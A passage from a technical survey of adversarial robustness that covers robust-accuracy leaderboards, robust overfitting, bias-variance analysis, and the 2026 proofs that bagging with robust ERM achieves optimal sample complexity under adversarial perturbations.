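| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
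| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. Progress on the CIFAR-10 benchmark seems to have slowed since then. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, from October 2026, still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% as the state of the art.

On ImageNet, a network outside this list did much better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same radius. Their network has a billion weights and trained on about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small versions of the images with a one-step attack, then finished with full-sized images and a three-step attack. They tested on 5,000 images, which gives a Hoeffding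 margin of ±1.9 points, so chance is unlikely to account for a lead of 9 points.

The survey gives no training accuracies for the leaderboard entries, so these results show how high the test adversarial risk still is, but not how much of that risk is due to the generalisation gap.

Developers have also reused the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, building on whatever scored well. The ±2.0-point margin for 100 models therefore does not strictly cover the 98 networks in the main CIFAR-10 ranking. Rice and colleagues' comparison suggests that choosing an epoch on the test set gains only about 0.2 points, but nobody can repeat that check for years of choices about architecture and training.

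### How attacks distort the gap

Attacks can understate the training adversarial risk as well as the test adversarial risk. The two mistakes cancel only if they are equally large:

true gap = measured gap + (share of test examples with a missed error) − (share of training examples with a missed error)

An attack can miss more errors on the training set than on the test set, because the network appears to withstand it on almost every training image. In the 2018 example, the attack failed on 96% of training images and 47% of test images, a gap of 49 points. If a perfect attack broke another 15% of the training images and another 5% of the test images, the true gap would be 39 points.

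The choice of attack makes a small difference to the risk measured on test data. AutoAttack typically finds errors on about 1% more of the images than projected gradient descent with 40 steps. Rice and colleagues found that switching to their own version of projected gradient descent raised one network's measured risk from 42.3% to 43.2%. Certificates could bound the true gap, which is at least the test attack loss minus the training certificate loss and at most the test certificate loss minus the training attack loss. For large adversarially trained networks, however, conservative certificates would usually make this interval too wide to be useful.

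### Bias, variance and voting

If adversarial training makes a network too sensitive to its particular sample, networks trained on different samples should disagree, and combining them should help. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured this disagreement in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*. Under squared loss, the expected test risk is the sum of the variance, which measures how much predictions change with the training sample, and the bias, which is the loss of the average prediction. To estimate both, they split the training set in half and trained a network adversarially on each half. They measured the risk on unaltered test images, so their results concern how adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy.

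On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, the bias was larger than the variance and grew steadily with the training radius. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could no longer fit the altered training images almost perfectly.

A proposed explanation should reproduce this pattern, and some do not. One popular explanation is that adversarial training makes the decision boundary jagged, which people usually illustrate in two dimensions. A simple model of this kind did not show the pattern with up to 5 coordinates, but did with 10 or more. Logistic regression on a mixture of two Gaussians came close to reproducing the pattern, so it doesn't require a neural network. Adding fresh random noise to the images at every training step also produced it, but adding noise once, before training, did not.

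The split between bias and variance also helps explain why some remedies work better than others. Early stopping reduced the variance but slightly increased the bias, and widening the network reduced only the variance. Unlabelled data and pre-training reduced the bias.

No one seems to have published measurements of how bagging, the method in the 2026 proofs, affects the adversarial gap when each voter is a neural network trained on a random part of the sample. If the results of Yu and colleagues carry over to adversarial loss, averaging would reduce only the smaller part of the risk. However, a majority vote under attack may not behave like an average under squared loss.

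Combining networks improved accuracy under attack in two experiments. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), a majority vote of three networks, each trained with a different method, reached 57.32%, more than any of the three alone. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) combines up to eight networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and picks one at random for each prediction. Each network alone had about 62% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, and using eight added less than 3 points. These are gains in test accuracy, so they don't show whether the gap between training and test accuracy shrank.

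### Fitting noisy labels with a smooth function

A different explanation starts from errors in the labels. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a predictor must have an adversarial gap if it fits noisy labels too well while changing slowly with its input. The result came from work on a question that Bubeck and Sellke had posed about their law of robustness, under which fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more weights than just fitting it.

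The labels and the predictor's outputs are now numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference. Let v be the average variance of the label given the input, which is the part of the label that no predictor can foresee. Let R̂₀ be the ordinary training loss, and suppose that moving the input by a Euclidean distance of 1 changes the output by at most L. Then

adversarial gap ≥ v − (√R̂₀ + Lr)²

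The proof is short. No predictor can have a population loss below v, and an adversary can only raise it. On the training set, the adversary changes each output by at most Lr, so the training adversarial loss is at most (√R̂₀ + Lr)². The lower bound on the gap is positive when

Lr < √v − √R̂₀

Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1 and a random 10% of labels are flipped. The average label is then 0.8 or −0.8, and v = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the predictor fits every training label exactly and Lr = 0.2, its training adversarial loss is at most 0.04 and its population adversarial loss is at least 0.36. The gap is therefore at least 0.32. If the predictor fits less closely, with R̂₀ = 0.16, the lower bound on the gap is zero.

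A predictor this smooth can fit the labels exactly only if training inputs labelled −1 and +1 are at least 2/L apart, which is 10r when Lr = 0.2. The bound also gives no information when the labels contain no noise.

The bound is largest without an adversary (r = 0), where it gives an ordinary gap of at least 0.36 in the example, and it weakens as r grows. So although label noise can force a gap under attack, this argument doesn't explain why adversarially trained networks have a larger gap under attack than without one.

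More and colleagues also use the inequality in the other direction, to show that a predictor that overfits noisy labels cannot be too smooth. Their general lower bound on L is of order n^(1/D). For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images and D = 3,072, this is 1.004 before constants, and doubling the number of images would barely change it.

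## Robust learning at the ordinary sample cost (2026)

For some classes the general bound from 2019 grew exponentially with the VC dimension d, and nobody knew whether an adversary could really make learning that expensive. Two papers answered the question in 2026. In August, Montasser proved that in the realisable case a sample of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough, whatever the perturbation map. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published a more elementary proof of the same bound, which they had found independently, and added an agnostic bound of order

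(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

These are the ordinary rates, so no bound that covers every perturbation map can be lower by more than a constant factor.

Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain both rates from one inequality. Let R* be the lowest population adversarial risk in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner returns a predictor ĥ with

R(ĥ) ≤ R* + C ( √( R*(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n )

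where C is the same constant for all classes, perturbation maps and distributions. In the realisable case R* is 0 and only the last term remains. Otherwise the excess risk depends on how large R* is. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 130,000, and ignoring C, it is about 0.5 percentage points when R* is 25% and 0.1 points when R* is 1%.

Both learners use bagging, the voting heuristic that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging with ordinary ERM is optimal in the realisable case without an adversary. The 2026 learners replace ERM with RERM.

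AI models contributed to both proofs. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex while developing several of the ideas. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and they take full responsibility for the content.

### Binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner for the realisable case is short enough to give in full:

1. Run RERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the training sample, including the empty one.
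2. At any input z, compute the score b(z), which is the share of these 2^n predictors that output 1 at z.
3. Output 1 if b(z) is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Keeping each example independently with probability 1/2 makes every subset equally likely. The number of examples kept has a binomial distribution, hence the name. RERM may break ties by any fixed rule that does not depend on the order of the examples.

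A single RERM predictor fails on an example if it errs anywhere in U(x), but the vote fails only if about half of the predictors err at the same point. Montasser expresses the difference as a change in the order of two operations:

- for a single predictor, find its worst z, then average over the samples that could have produced it
- for the vote, find the share of samples whose predictor errs at z, then take the worst z

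The first quantity can stay above a constant however large n is, as in the 2019 construction with private points. The second is small for every class of finite VC dimension d once n is large compared with d.

The class with private points, built for n examples, is a good test case. All labels are 1, every predictor is vulnerable at n of the 3n inputs, and each private point belongs to only one predictor. Suppose the vote is trained on n + 1 examples with example i left out. To fool this vote on example i, the adversary needs a private point belonging to a predictor h that received more than half of the votes. RERM returns h only on subsets that contain none of h's vulnerable inputs. If h were vulnerable at one of the n remaining examples, half of the subsets would contain that example, and h could receive at most half of the votes. So h must be vulnerable at example i and at none of the others.

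Each such predictor accounts for more than a quarter of all 2^(n+1) subsets of the full list, so there can be at most three such predictors. The vote therefore makes at most three leave-one-out mistakes, and its expected population adversarial risk is at most 3/(n + 1). With n = 1,000 this bound is about 0.3%, whereas every proper learner has an expected risk of at least 25% on some distribution in the same block.

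### At most 60d leave-one-out mistakes

In other classes many predictors can share a weak point, so the general proof needs a different counting argument. Suppose some predictor in the class has zero adversarial loss on a list of m = n + 1 examples. Let q be the number of examples in the list on which the vote fails under attack after training on the other n. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however long the list is.

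1. For each of the q failures, fix one perturbation z_i in U(x_i) at which the vote trained without example i is wrong. Call it the witness for example i. The rest of the proof looks only at these q points, so it makes no difference if U(x_i) is infinite.
2. Exactly 2^(m−1) subsets of the list omit example i, and these are the subsets that vote on it. At least half of their predictors are wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets produce a predictor that is wrong at z_i, and the average predictor errs on at least q/4 witnesses.
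3. Let s be the share of subsets whose predictor errs on at least q/5 witnesses. No predictor errs on more than q, so the average number of errors is at most sq + (1 − s)q/5. This can reach q/4 only if s is at least 1/16.
4. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class can label the q witnesses in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q ≥ d, so there are at most that many patterns of errors. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) different subsets.
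5. If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a predictor that is correct on the whole of U(x_i), and so at z_i. Every subset that produces the pattern in step 4 must therefore omit all the examples whose witnesses it gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, so at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets qualify.

Steps 4 and 5 are compatible only if

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

At q = 60d the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The left side also grows faster as q increases beyond 60d, so q must be below 60d.

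Unlike in the ghost-sample argument, the ordinary Sauer–Shelah lemma is enough here, because the vote determines the witnesses and they stay fixed while the proof compares the predictors in the class.

### The bound in numbers

By the leave-one-out identity, the expected population adversarial risk after n examples is at most

60d/(n + 1)

For d = 10, this reaches 1% at n = 59,999, whereas the 2019 formula gives about 30 million for the worst classes, ignoring constant factors.

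The constant 60 was chosen for convenience and is not sharp. For d = 10, the inequality above already fails at q = 349, so the vote makes at most 348 leave-one-out mistakes. About 34,800 examples are therefore enough to bring the expected risk down to 1%.

For larger classes the bound can still exceed 1, which makes it useless because a risk is never greater than 1. For halfspaces on CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,073, so with n = 50,000 training images, 60d/(n + 1) is 3.7. Solving the inequality directly improves the limit on q to about 32d, but the bound is still about 2. With the constant 60, the bound reaches 1% only at about 18 million images.

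### Montasser's bootstrap version

For each voter, Montasser's learner picks a length t at random between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement (as in Breiman's bagging) from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. The final predictor is the majority vote.

The proof begins with voters trained on fresh samples from P. For an example (x, y), let a(x, y) be the largest probability, over all z in U(x), that RERM trained on n fresh examples misclassifies z. Montasser proves that

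E[ a(x, y)² ] ≤ c·d/n

for some constant c. To see why, choose one perturbation φ(x) for every input x before drawing any sample, and move each x to φ(x). This gives an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. RERM never errs on the moved training inputs, since it is correct on all their perturbations. A recent result for ordinary learning, which Montasser takes from work on votes of three predictors, then bounds the average squared probability of error by c·d/n.

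This holds for any φ, so it holds for the φ that maps each x to the z with the highest error probability. This φ depends on P and RERM but not on the particular sample. The argument fails for a single predictor because the adversary sees the predictor first and picks a different φ for each sample.

By Markov's inequality, a(x, y) is at least 1/2 on at most a fraction 4c·d/n of examples, and the vote can fail only on those. Montasser uses the second moment because the classical bound on the first moment has an extra factor of log(n/d).

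A real learner has only one sample, so Montasser applies the result to the uniform distribution over a list of n + 1 examples. A draw of n examples with replacement misses any given example with probability at least 1/e. If the draw contains the example, RERM makes no errors on that example's perturbations. The error rate among voters trained without the example is therefore at most e times the error rate among all voters. The leave-one-out vote can fail only where a(x, y) is at least 1/(2e), about 0.18, which is again true for a fraction of order d/n of the examples.

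### From expected risk to high probability

The prefix technique described earlier turns the bound on expected risk into one that holds with high probability. Both papers take it from *Optimal PAC Bounds without Uniform Convergence* by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2023). In the realisable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one binomial-bagging vote on the first t examples for each t from about n/4 to n − 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk of these votes is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

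The learner returns the majority of the votes. If the adversary fools this majority at some z, at least half of the votes are wrong at z, so the majority's risk is at most twice the average risk of the votes.

The constant is larger for the final majority than for the separate votes. The bounds of 60d/(t + 1) on the separate votes' expected risks average about 111d/n, and the factor of 2 raises this to 222d/n. For d = 10, guaranteeing an expected risk of at most 1% for the final majority therefore takes about 222,000 examples instead of 60,000, not counting any extra needed to allow for an unlucky sample.

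### Learning the threshold in the agnostic case

When no predictor in the class has zero adversarial risk, a majority vote is not accurate enough, because its error can be twice the voters' average error. Suppose the worst score over U(x) is 0.5 on a tenth of the examples, which are all labelled 0, and the voters are unanimous and correct on the rest. The voters' average error at the worst perturbations is then 5%. A vote with its threshold at 1/2 fails on 10% of the examples, while one with its threshold at 0.6 fails on none. The factor of 2 changes only the constant in the realisable case, but in the agnostic case it would turn the guarantee R* + ε into 2R* + ε.

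The same problem had slowed progress in the ordinary theory. As Gao and Qian (2026) recount in *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses*, Philip Long had extended the one-inclusion graph to samples on which the best predictor makes s mistakes, with a bound of order s + d on the leave-one-out mistakes. In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy improved this bound to s plus a term of order √(sd) + d in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. Because the coefficient of s is exactly 1 in the new bound, they could derive an optimal agnostic rate.

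Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a similar bound under attack. For each example i, let p_i be the largest share of the predictors trained without it that err at a single point of U(x_i). If the best predictor in the class has adversarial loss 1 on s examples in the list, then for every α > 0,

Σ max(p_i − α, 0) ≤ s + C·d/α

The proof draws a random subset of the examples and compares those it keeps with those it omits. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more mistakes than the best predictor for the full list, which makes s/2 mistakes there on average. On the omitted examples, the average number of errors at the witnesses is half the sum of the p_i. The difference between the two counts is a sum of errors with random signs. Since the witnesses are fixed, the ordinary Rademacher bound limits this sum to order √(dN), where N is the number of examples with p_i above α. Subtracting α from each of these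 p_i removes αN in total, and √(dN) exceeds αN by at most a constant times d/α.

The learner divides its sample into three blocks:

1. For each t from n/3 to 2n/3, it computes the binomial-bagging score on the first t examples. It then averages these scores at every input.
2. On the last third of the sample, it finds the threshold u for which "output 1 if the average score is at least u" has the lowest adversarial risk.
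3. It returns the predictor with this threshold.

Choosing the threshold u takes few examples, because only the highest score over U(x) matters for an example labelled 0 and only the lowest for an example labelled 1. Each example therefore reduces to one number, and the problem becomes learning a threshold on a line, which has VC dimension 1. A good threshold exists because, if u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of failing on an example equals its worst score error, and some u does at least as well as this average. The learner does not need to know d or R*, and α appears only in the proof.

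Montasser's agnostic bound uses the 2019 reduction to the realisable case instead. It gives an excess risk of order

√( (d log² n + log(1/δ))/n )

At n = 130,000, log² n is about 139, so the sample size is well above the optimal rate.

### How many times the learner must call RERM

Running RERM on 2^n subsets is impossible for any realistic n, but a random sample of the subsets is enough. By uniform convergence for the dual class, on the order of d* + log(1/δ) voters suffice to keep the sampled score within 1/4 of the exact score at every input simultaneously. Montasser's algorithm makes this many calls to RERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri's algorithm makes slightly more for each prefix, and they work out the sampled version only for the realisable case. The calls do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, unlike the boosting rounds of the 2019 learner.

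The dual VC dimension d* therefore now affects the amount of computation instead of the sample size. It is at most polynomial in d for feedforward networks with threshold units, but exponential for the worst classes. As Montasser notes, three calls to ERM are enough in ordinary learning because the voters only have to be right at the one input that arrives. In robust learning, however, an adversary can look for a point where the few sampled voters are wrong together.

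Montasser proves that the dependence on d* is sometimes unavoidable. For every d and n, there is a collection of classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 such that any learner making at most d* − 1 calls to RERM fails on one of them, meaning that on some realisable distribution its population adversarial risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds however the learner combines the returned predictors, and more examples do not help because the construction grows with n.

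The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows how a learner with two calls fails. The class has a very large number of predictors, and RERM has returned two of them, f₁ and f₂. Somewhere in an unseen part of the input space are two points, A and B, with these labels:

| Predictor | Output at A | Output at B |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| All others, including the target | 1 | 0 |

The adversary presents A when the correct label is 1 and B when it is 0. Since f₁ and f₂ each give the same output at both points and the inputs are arranged at random, the learner cannot tell A from B and is wrong about half the time. With a third distinct predictor f₃, the majority correctly outputs 1 at A and 0 at B. For general d, at most 2^d − 1 predictors in this class are wrong at any point the adversary can use. Any d* distinct predictors therefore have a correct majority everywhere, but with d* −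 1 the adversary can still use a pair of points like A and B.

This lower bound applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM. A learner given the arrangement of the inputs could identify A and B without calling RERM. The bound also counts each call as one step, although even one exact RERM call is infeasible for a neural network.

### What happens to the earlier bounds

The new rate improves several bounds for special cases. The table gives orders of magnitude for d = 10 and ε = 0.01 in the realisable case. It omits constants, terms in δ and logarithms of 1/ε. The new bound is 1,000 examples in every row.

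| Setting | Earlier bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any perturbation map, with d* = 2,047 | d·d*/ε | 2 million |
| At most k = 1,000 perturbations per input | d log k/ε | 6,900 |
| Balls in 3,072 dimensions, with tolerance γ = 1 | (d log d + dD log(1 + 1/γ))/ε | 2.1 million |

The bound for finite perturbation sets came from a single call to RERM, whereas removing log k from it takes on the order of d* calls. Tolerance now reduces the worst-case sample size by at most a constant, although it still allows nearly proper learners.

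Hanneke and Shaeiri's inequality also reduces the number of unlabelled inputs needed for semi-supervised learning in the realisable case. The best predictor there has an adversarial risk of at most ε/3 on the guessed labels, so with the inequality the learner needs on the order of d/ε unlabelled inputs instead of d·d*/ε.

The result also proves Montasser and colleagues' third conjecture from 2022, that their dimension g is at most a constant times d. Binomial bagging gives an explicit constant. For each edge of the global one-inclusion graph, the vote is trained on the examples that the two data sets share, and the edge is directed towards the data set whose label the vote predicts at z. An example then has an outgoing edge only if the vote makes a leave-one-out mistake on it, so no adversarial out-degree exceeds 60d. Since g is the largest n for which some out-degree must reach n/3, it is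 at most 180d.

Some classes can even keep a proper learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider classes with a finite projection number κ. This is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of predictors in the class, some predictor in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/κ of them dissent. Replacing the vote with this predictor gives a proper robust learner with a sample size of order

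(κd log κ + log(1/δ))/ε

The best earlier bound of this kind had κ² in place of κ and covered only ordinary loss. κ is infinite for the 2019 class on which every proper learner fails. If the collection contains all the predictors from a large block, each of them has private points where it alone differs from the majority, so no predictor in the block agrees with the majority at every private point.

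### Consistency with the earlier lower bounds

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved a √D lower bound for one family of distributions. The 2026 theorems instead compare the worst distributions for ordinary and robust learning. In the two-Gaussian problem with D = 100 million, one training example was enough without an attack, and 200 were enough under attack. Both numbers are far below the worst-case rate for halfspaces, which at ε = 0.01 is 10 billion examples even without an adversary. An adversary can therefore make an easy distribution much harder to learn without making it harder than the worst distribution. The 2018 lower bound applies to every learner, including bagging.

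The exponential lower bounds for conjunctions and halfspaces under the true-label definition are also unaffected. They apply to a different loss, and the RERM in these proofs requires the label that applies throughout U(x) to be known.

A more surprising case is the 2022 theorem by Montasser and colleagues that local learners can fail on problems that need no examples at all. Binomial bagging is a local learner, because it uses U only at the training inputs, when it runs RERM. The theorem doesn't contradict its bound, because the class in the proof can give the middle points of all its pairs any labels and so has infinite VC dimension. If we keep only the 3n pairs in the distribution, d is 3n and the bound 60d/(n + 1) is far above 1.

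Overfitting in adversarially trained networks is consistent with the new results for two reasons. First, the theorems apply to a vote, while adversarial training returns a single network. Second, the VC dimension d of an image network is far too large for the bound to be informative. If d were ten million, the bound 60d/(n + 1) would be about 12,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set, so it would hold even if a vote of such networks failed on every new image.

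Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether voting among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting. Each voter would train on less data than a single network does, since binomial bagging keeps half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images on average and Montasser's version gives each voter about 19,800 distinct images. The proofs for the realisable case also require each voter to classify every perturbation of its own training examples correctly, which adversarial training achieves only approximately.

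### What remains open

The worst-case rate is an upper bound, and some combinations of class and perturbation map can need far fewer examples. The dimension g gives the number needed for each combination up to logarithmic factors, but it is hard to compute because it involves every way of directing the edges of a graph. Hanneke and Shaeiri list as open the 2022 conjecture that a simpler dimension, which ignores the directions, would suffice. Neither paper resolves the related conjecture that the robust shattering dimension can stay bounded while g grows.

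No paper published by early December 2026 appears to improve on either theorem, but researchers have applied the same methods to related problems. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) also combines leave-one-out learners on prefixes with a threshold chosen on held-out data. It reaches the rate (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for classes whose predictors may be undefined at some inputs. Robust learning is not a special case of that problem because, as Montasser and colleagues explained in 2022, a learner for partial classes guarantees few errors on inputs drawn from P, but not on altered versions of them.

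The running time is still a separate problem, since all these learners treat RERM as a single step. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, study what an efficient algorithm can do when the inputs are Gaussian. They compete with all predictors for which an input lies within Euclidean distance r of the decision boundary with probability at most Kr, for every r. Their algorithm returns a predictor whose population adversarial risk at radius r is at most

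lowest ordinary risk among these predictors + O(Kr)

and its running time is D raised to a power of order 1/r², up to logarithmic factors. The term O(Kr) does not shrink as the sample grows, so this is a weaker guarantee than the agnostic one.

Computing exactly how much a polynomial varies within distance r of an input is NP-hard, so Lange and colleagues avoid the natural method of fitting a polynomial to the labels while limiting that variation directly. They give the polynomial an extra input a, which stands for distance, and require the polynomial to increase with a at least as fast as it can change with x. The algorithm can enforce this requirement without searching the ball of radius r around x. After some smoothing, the polynomial's values at a = r and a = −r bound its range over that ball.
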